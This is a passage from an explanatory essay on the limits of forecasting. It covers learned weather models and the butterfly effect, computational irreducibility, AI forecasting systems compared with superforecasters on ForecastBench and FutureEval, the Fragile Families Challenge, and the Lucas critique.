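GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing Lorenz's argument. In a 2023 experiment that Palmer describes, Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, then repeated them with differences a thousand times smaller. These tiny differences grew extremely fast at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in Pangu-Weather, which is an AI model like GraphCast.

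Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found the same gap in a range of other learned models (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). These models are chaotic, but small differences grow at the same exponential rate however small they start, as in Lorenz's 1963 equations. The first formula in this section therefore gives these models no finite horizon.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones stand for small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks with the same design, varying only which variables the training data included and how often they were sampled. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. In those trained on all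 the variables, sampled at short intervals, errors grew explosively, as they do in the toy system itself, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather has a similar trade-off. Its developers released four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues went from the 24-hour version to the one-hour version, butterfly-like growth appeared, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the toy system provides, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate.

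Their explanation is that a learned model picks up the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions, so it avoids their errors. This helps it forecast next week's pressure patterns, but it is a drawback for finding out how predictable the atmosphere is or producing an ensemble whose spread accurately reflects the uncertainty.

Newer models that produce ensembles directly may not fix this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, using a single starting date, and found that errors spread from small scales to large ones but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. In three of the models, the small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the first step, so only NeuralGCM really had room to show rapid growth, and it did not.

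A sceptic can therefore say that Vonich and Hakim measured the predictability of GraphCast, which is smoother than the atmosphere. They reply that the hindcasts tracked real weather, not another GraphCast run. If a model without the butterfly effect can follow the real atmosphere for a month, perhaps small-scale errors hardly affect the large scales. This reply is good only if the hindcasts are not overfitted, which their later paper leaves open. For now, two to three weeks remains the best estimate of the limit for predicting a particular day's large-scale weather.

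Learned models do not get that far in practice. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) attributes their poor performance beyond two weeks to training them to reproduce every detail of the atmosphere, including unpredictable ones, which blurs their forecasts until they are little better than the seasonal average. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some stopped reproducing the seasons. These are faults in particular models that developers may well fix, and they are weak evidence about the limit itself.

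### Systems with no shortcut

Chaos would not matter to a forecaster who knew a system's starting state exactly, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram pointed out in the 1980s that even this forecaster might have no quick way to predict its later state. Astronomers can calculate the date of a distant eclipse without simulating every hour until then. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work.

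His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has just one black cell, a formula gives the colour of any later cell. For a cell in the millionth row, the formula requires comparing about 20 binary digits.

Rule 30 is barely more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes the colour its left neighbour had. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. From one black cell, the rule produces a central column that looks random. Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing this column, and in 2019 he offered $10,000 for settling the question. For another automaton, rule 110, a stronger limit on prediction is proven. Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 can run any computer program,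 given the right starting row. A general method for predicting whether a given pattern will ever appear in it would therefore solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that.

Irreducibility limits forecasting less than it seems to. It concerns the number of steps, so a computer can still predict a system by carrying out the steps faster than the system does. This fails when the system does far more in a second than the computer can, as when the computer simulates an atmosphere molecule by molecule.

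Few people want a forecast of every molecule. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an automaton can be irreducible in detail and still have coarse features that are easy to predict. One of their examples is rule 146, which produces disorderly patterns. They divided the row into blocks of three cells, looked only every third step, and recorded only whether each block was entirely black. A block is entirely black at one look if and only if it and both its neighbours were entirely black at the previous look. Anyone can therefore predict whether a block will be black after 1,000 looks without running the automaton, by checking whether that block and the 1,000 blocks on each side of it are all black in the starting row.

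In later work they found some coarse description of this kind for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. Rule 30 was among the 16 exceptions, though they had searched only small blocks. Some of the coarse features are useless. In rule 110, for example, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can never appear after the first row. This is an exact and permanent prediction about a system that can run any program, but it barely helps anyone predict what the program will do.

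Whether irreducibility matters therefore depends on the question. Learned weather models are good evidence that the atmosphere has useful coarse features, since a network that jumps 24 hours at a time forecasts large-scale patterns better than one that advances one hour at a time. A national birth rate and an election result both sum up millions of individual decisions. The birth rate usually changes slowly, but a few thousand votes can change the winner of a close election.

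### Missing information

When a forecast fails, people often conclude that the outcome was unpredictable. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that this is always a claim about a particular set of data. They divide the gap between an outcome and its prediction into four parts:

outcome − prediction = model error + error from mismeasured outcomes + error from missing or mismeasured inputs + ε.

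Better methods and data could shrink the first three terms, but not ε, the randomness that would remain with perfect data and a perfect model. The size of ε depends on what is being predicted. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is different from predicting when. They argue that nobody can measure ε directly because nobody can know that the other terms have reached zero. Researchers who find people's lives hard to predict have therefore shown only that those lives are hard to predict with the data and methods available at the time.

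Other researchers are more confident that the limit can be found. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review methods for estimating the upper limit of accuracy, for instance from how regular past data is. They want these estimates to guide investment. For example, they see no value for farming in spending heavily on monthly forecasts if farmers need 80% accuracy and forecasts fall below that after ten days.

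An estimated ceiling on predictability applies to forecasters who have the same data, and it may no longer hold when somebody finds a new kind of data. For example, the central column of Rule 30 passes many tests of randomness, so an estimate based only on that column would put the ceiling at the accuracy of a coin toss, but someone who knew the rule and the starting row could predict every cell.

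If, as Yan and Rahal argue, failure to predict an outcome can never prove it unpredictable, that failure can't support the hope that more data will help either. The best guide is how much adding data has helped before. If several new kinds of data have each improved the forecasts only slightly, the next kind probably won't transform them. Some missing information is also physically impossible to collect. Nobody will ever record every eddy in every cloud, and if Lorenz was right, a forecaster who recorded all but the smallest could predict only days further ahead.

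### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Some information is missing because it does not exist yet. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can predict that growth. He argued that this limit is logical, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper applied this argument to calculating machines as well as to scientists.

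The first premise holds for much of history, but not for every question. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Without that idea, nobody could have forecast the world politics of 1950 very well. By contrast, the people who will be 40 in twenty years are already alive, so a forecast of their number depends little on new science.

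The second premise holds for the content of a discovery but is much weaker for its timing and effects. People can predict that a discovery will happen without being able to make it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. The trend lasted for decades, although he could not have described most of the inventions that sustained it. A forecaster can also estimate the probability that someone will find a vaccine for a given disease within ten years, and a long record of such forecasts would show whether the probabilities were calibrated. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, but he rejected the idea that history as a whole follows a course that science can foresee.

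His logical point also does not limit how soon a discovery can come. A machine that reasoned much faster than people could find a result years before they did and then forecast its consequences. It still could not forecast the consequences of its own later discoveries, particularly those that depend on experiments nobody has run. If such machines came to do most of the world's research, more of the future would depend on results they did not yet have, so long-range forecasts of society could become less accurate even as forecasters became more capable.

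## Can AI forecast political and economic events as well as the best people?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. As recently as mid-2025 they were clearly worse. Nobody has shown that they are clearly better, and hardly anyone has tested them on events years or decades away.

AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments are among the best. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

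### How a forecasting system works

Developers can train weather models on decades of measurements, but no such dataset exists for coalition collapses or trade wars. Developers of political and economic forecasting systems therefore usually start with a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and write a program, called a scaffold, that guides it through the research.

Suppose the question is whether a country's coalition government will fall before the end of March. The scaffold has the model split this into smaller questions, such as whether a budget vote is due and which party might leave. The model searches for news on each one and discards pages that are old or irrelevant. It also looks for a base rate, which is how often the event happened in comparable cases. If four of 40 similar coalitions fell within three months, the base rate is 10%. News that a coalition partner has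 threatened to leave might raise the estimate to 15%.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the simple bots that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs on its own behalf. Metaculus instructs them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could come about. They must also put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

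Most systems then repeat the process, often with models from several companies, and combine the answers. If five runs give 8%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 45%, the median is 15%, so the outlying 45% does not skew the result. Finally, the system may correct its calibration, for instance by lowering its 90% forecasts if the events it gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), successful bots also cap their probabilities, which limits the damage when they are confident and wrong.

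Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. It noted that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed, and that a fall might be hard to prove because the United States doesn't routinely count colds.

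Speed is probably these systems' main advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting start-up called Preseen, says that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. He thinks human judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long. But he says the systems can be overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

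### ForecastBench

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question, dataset and market. A program generates the dataset questions from public data on subjects such as share prices, economic indicators and armed conflict. The market questions come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Each kind counts for half of the overall score.

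FRI gave a p-value for each leading system. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference is real.

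A test with too little data can fail to find a difference between two forecasters, so a high p-value does not prove that they are equally good. FRI says the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

AI did better on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. FRI expected language models to be good at these, because the questions mostly require looking up data and finding base rates. It was more impressed that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes that market questions often require such judgment. One of FRI's examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which Good Judgment considers effectively a dataset question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'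 predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its criticisms can be checked.

Its main complaint is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites experimental evidence that teams beat individuals. FRI accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and has announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. However, the design also gives the humans an advantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This objection applies less to Cassi's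 system, which combines several models.

The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), explains how ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions. It subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. The difference between these margins is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either one. The adjustment also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, the comparison understates how much AI has improved.

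AI systems may also score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. It is reasonable to give these two results more weight than the best of 527 would normally deserve, because other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the tests.

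ForecastBench's own baseline models depended heavily on the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price. But they lacked the research tools that the leading systems use, so these scores don't show how the leading systems would do without it. The superforecasters saw prices too, and at least one wrote that a market price of 36% looked about right.

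An AI's copying of market prices matters most to someone who needs a forecast that no market has made. A government asking whether a neighbouring regime will survive the year may have no market price to give the AI, and ForecastBench's market questions cannot show how accurate the AI's forecast would be without one.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. This suggests that superforecasters may be better than the market, but there are only about eight such decisions a year, and an overconfident forecaster also looks good whenever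 the likely outcome happens.

### FutureEval

Metaculus tests AI against people who are forecasting at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the platform answer some of the same questions as the bots. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March.

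In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the 99 comparison questions would not affect the selection. It then combined the forecasts of these ten bots, and separately those of the professionals.

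For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

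| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The improvement since Q2 2025 is too large to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a modest advantage that this tournament was too small to detect.

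Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Wilson warns that luck affects rankings of many individuals more than it affects a comparison of two teams. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots did not help.

Both the models and the scaffolds seem to have contributed to the improvement. Metaculus tested two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering did better all eight times. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots fell from second of 96 in Q2 2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers got more out of elaborate scaffolds. Changing the search service made no clear difference.

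### The Metaculus Cup and luck

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others took second and fifth place. The Cup is an open seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. One of Metaculus's simple bots had come 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

First place in one contest is weak evidence of being the best forecaster. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. Entrants also differ in how much work they do. All 36 who beat the Metaculus bot in 2025 had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and answering that many is much easier for a program than for someone with a job. Telling the Future compares the results of such tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems in the top five than for one, but the three results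 are not fully independent evidence, because systems that use similar models and read the same news tend to be right or wrong together.

Reported trading profits are even harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi, a prediction market, in seven months. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. People who lost their stake are less likely to publicise it, so these cases are weak evidence of how a typical AI trader does.

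The results of public trading contests include losses as well as gains. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a contest with four two-week rounds. In each round, eight leading models were given $10,000 each to trade US technology shares. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. They traded too often and at the wrong times. But these were mostly general models without a specialised research system, and a good forecaster can still lose money by betting too much at once.

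### Will AI clearly beat trained people?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

Their prediction allows for parity, so it has survived so far. But it looks less likely to hold than it did in mid-2025, when the bots were far behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Comparing people with AI is also getting harder, because top forecasters already use AI for research. If people who use AI do no better than AI alone, their own judgment may add little on these questions.

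Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical that AI will become good at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions, according to Prospect. Average scores are a poor test of this ability. Among 99 events that each have a 1% chance, about one will happen, and a forecaster who always answers 1% will look excellent. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain.

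Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. One underestimate of the overall pace would cause many of these misses, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of independent errors. Still, starting from a base rate and favouring the status quo is a bad method when change is accelerating.

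### Forecasts of years and decades

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short-range questions. FutureEval's spring questions resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are weighted towards the shortest horizons. Governments often need to forecast much further ahead, for instance when they build a reservoir or sign an arms treaty.

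The best evidence on people's long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked about changes to national borders. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

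They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, but often enough that "no change" is not always right. Forecasters needed no great skill to see that Pakistan was likelier than Ireland to build a bomb, so a harder test was whether specialists could beat well-informed generalists. Specialists did so on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell on both subjects as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage even on the shorter forecasts.

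The specialists' advantage depended partly on how events turned out. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think. The study is therefore evidence that some long-range political forecasting is possible, but not that experts are generally good at it. In Tetlock's earlier work, specialists struggled to predict changes in leadership, policy and the economy better than simple base rates did, even over five years or less.

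Computers could correct one common human error. If an event has the same independent probability f each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore becomes a 63% risk over a century. People often fail to raise their estimates enough as the period gets longer. An AI system can do this calculation correctly, but the result is only as accurate as the annual estimate, f. If the true annual risk is 0.5%, the risk over a century is 39%, and many decades without nuclear war would be consistent with either annual risk.

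Slow feedback makes skill at long-range forecasting hard to acquire as well as hard to prove. In 25 years, someone who makes three-month forecasts can predict, check and correct 100 times, while someone who makes 25-year forecasts can do so only once. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that practice on short questions could teach the wrong habits. Expecting things to change slowly works well over three months but may fail over thirty years. An AI company will also have replaced its model long before the results come in.

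Old long-range forecasts are hard to score. The funder Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague or couldn't be checked with the information available, and few gave probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses a better record, the precise forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but those results cover only the first three years of forecasts meant to inform much longer-term judgments.

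AI offers a new way to test long-range forecasting. A developer can give a model only documents from before, say, the last 25 years and ask it what happened next, which wouldn't work with people because they can't forget what they know. Start-ups already do this over shorter periods to improve their systems. The danger is leakage, where the model has information from after the date of the supposed forecast. It may have learned the outcome in training, or an old web page may contain a later edit. Live tests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this because nobody knows the answers yet. The *Financial Times* test reduced the risk by taking account of when each model's training data ended.

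That method cannot produce a 25-year test with today's models, because they were all trained on text about the past 25 years. The cleanest version would put Tetlock's questions to a model trained only on text written before around 1997. But that model would have far less text to learn from than a current model, so a poor score would not show that a current model's forecasts for 2051 are poor.

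## Can AI predict individual lives and the effects of a policy?

AI is poor at predicting what will happen to a particular person several years from now. Even with thousands of facts about each child in a study, computers have done only slightly better than a formula that uses one or a few of those facts. Predictions about large groups are often much better, and governments mostly need that kind. But a government must also judge how people would respond to a policy it has never tried, and a model that predicts well under the present rules can fail when the rules change.

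### The Fragile Families Challenge

An American study has followed several thousand children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, before they released the age-15 data, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues used the study to run a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge.

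The contest covered more than 4,200 families. Entrants received nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected by the time the child was nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these six outcomes for families whose results they had not seen. Researchers submitted 160 models.

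The organisers scored each model by R², which compares its errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error from always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were around 0.2. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the same grade for every child. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winning models.

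Salganik and another team have since tested whether the organisers happened to pick six difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

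The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical or slow to change, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Outcomes about parents were generally easier to predict than those about the teenagers.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning model with a formula that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The winning models' median gain in R² over these formulas was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was 0.06. The gain was larger for height, where the winning model scored 0.62 and the formula, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height at age nine, the formula scored 0.62 too.

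These results come from only 2,121 families, because the team is keeping the other half of the sample for a final check. The team used standard methods, and newer ones, including language models, might do better. Larger datasets could also help, though the choice of questions may matter more than the number of people. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large population register, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. The team's test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models learned from children of the same generation as those they were tested on.

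### Why the models missed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the contest's best model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know which children these were.

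Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for such children and their true average outcome. A better algorithm or a larger sample reduces only learning error. Irreducible error falls only if researchers change the task, for instance by asking new questions or predicting less far ahead.

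Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a stable and happy early childhood. Then her father died, and she later dropped out of high school. Another student, Charles, attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term when the survey measured his grades, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

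Other errors came from things the surveys could have measured but did not, or measured only roughly. If the same few questions had been missing for most families, a new survey could have added them, but the interviews did not show this pattern.

Explanations given in hindsight deserve some caution. A family can nearly always find an event that seems to explain a bad school report, and many children who lose a parent stay in school. The interviews are good evidence that important events happen after the data ends, but they can't show how much of the total error those events cause.

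Officials and companies nevertheless use predictions about individuals to decide whom to investigate, lend to or hire. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about AI forecasting came up earlier, examined eight such uses with two colleagues. According to AI Snake Oil's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, they found that all seven criticisms they had collected from past research applied to all eight. They relied partly on their own arguments, so the finding is not fully independent support for their doubts. A weak prediction can still be useful if people would predict even worse. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that using an algorithm for American bail decisions could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without increasing crime. That task covers a much shorter period than predicting a teenager's grades from early childhood.

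### Predicting what will spread

Life outcomes might be hard to predict because surveys are small and infrequent. Social media offers far more data. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied 852 million Twitter posts that linked to popular websites. They tried to predict how many times users would share each post, using only what was known before it appeared.

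Predictions based only on the content, such as its subject and how often people had shared the same link before, had an R² below 0.05. Adding how often the user's past posts had been shared raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. That record alone predicted almost as well as all the variables together. Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was due to luck. A post that a few people happen to share early reaches more people who can share it again, so chance events early on can greatly change how far it spreads.

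They also simulated a network in which they knew how appealing every item was. Predictions could be much more accurate there than on Twitter, but only if the items differed little in appeal and the forecaster knew each item's appeal almost exactly. Small errors in that knowledge considerably lowered the best possible accuracy.

A current language model could judge how funny or alarming each article is, which the 2016 models could not, but this might not improve predictions much. A link's past popularity should already reflect its appeal, even if that appeal is hard to describe, and past popularity added very little to the predictions.

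Forecasts get much better once something has begun to spread. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings, but it comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make. An official who can change a policy after seeing early results is in a better position than one who has to get it right beforehand.

### Why groups are easier to predict than people

Suppose that each of 10,000 pupils has a 10% chance of dropping out of school, and nothing in the data distinguishes the pupils. The best forecast for every pupil is 10%, which has an R² of 0. But if the pupils' outcomes are independent, the number who drop out will very probably be between 940 and 1,060, because chance events that keep some pupils in school are likely to offset those that make others leave.

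The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically falls from its expected value, is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]),

where N is the number of pupils, p is each one's chance of dropping out, and ρ is the correlation between any two pupils' outcomes. If ρ is 0, this gives 30 pupils. If ρ is only 0.01, perhaps because a recession would affect all of them, it gives about 300, and the likely range widens to roughly 400 to 1,600. Poor prediction for individuals is therefore compatible with good prediction for groups, provided that most of the error comes from accidents that strike people separately.

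Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier model of Twitter that predicted averages much better than individual posts. Its R² was about 0.34 for individual posts, but about 0.98 when the researchers compared average predictions with average results. Language models show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 estimated the average answers that 600 people would give to personality questions. Its estimates correlated strongly with the real averages, at 0.71 on one questionnaire and 0.85 on another, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. But Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", AI models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

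A new policy often affects everyone at once, so the errors in predicting its effects may not cancel out.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economic models fitted to past data are an unreliable guide to new policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, their expectations and behaviour change too, and the patterns the model has learned may no longer hold.

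His best-known example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment in some country really follows this rule, in percentages:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

When prices rise faster than people expected, firms hire more workers for a while. For thirty years the central bank has kept inflation around 2%, with random ups and downs, and everyone expects 2%. A computer that sees only inflation and unemployment will learn that

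unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

This formula fits thirty years of data perfectly, and it will continue to forecast accurately as long as the policy stays the same. If the government permanently raised inflation to 6%, the formula would predict a fall in unemployment to 3%. But people would soon expect 6% inflation, the gap between actual and expected inflation would disappear, and unemployment would return to 5% while inflation stayed at 6%.

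Another thirty years of data from the old policy would not correct the mistake, because expected inflation never moved under that policy. Some of the learned climate models had the same problem with carbon dioxide and sea temperature.

Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them, and to work out behaviour from that. This is hard because preferences may change too. His critique also does not show that the error is always large. The economist Christopher Sims argued in the 1980s that most policy decisions follow a familiar pattern, and that models based on past data can handle those fairly well. A small rise in interest rates, for example, resembles many earlier ones, whereas a country's first universal basic income has no such precedents.

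Governments can test some policies by offering them to a randomly chosen group and comparing the results with those of everyone else. This removes much of the guesswork, but experiments are slow and expensive, and a small one can mislead. For example, a training course might help a thousand people get jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, but it could not help people this way on the same scale if everybody took it.

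### Language models as stand-ins for people

If a computer could simulate how people would respond to a policy, a government could test thousands of ideas cheaply. Researchers usually give a language model the profile of an imaginary person, with details such as age, education and political party. They show the model what a real participant would see and ask how the imaginary person would answer. They repeat this for many profiles, with and without the message or policy they are testing. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted treatment effect.

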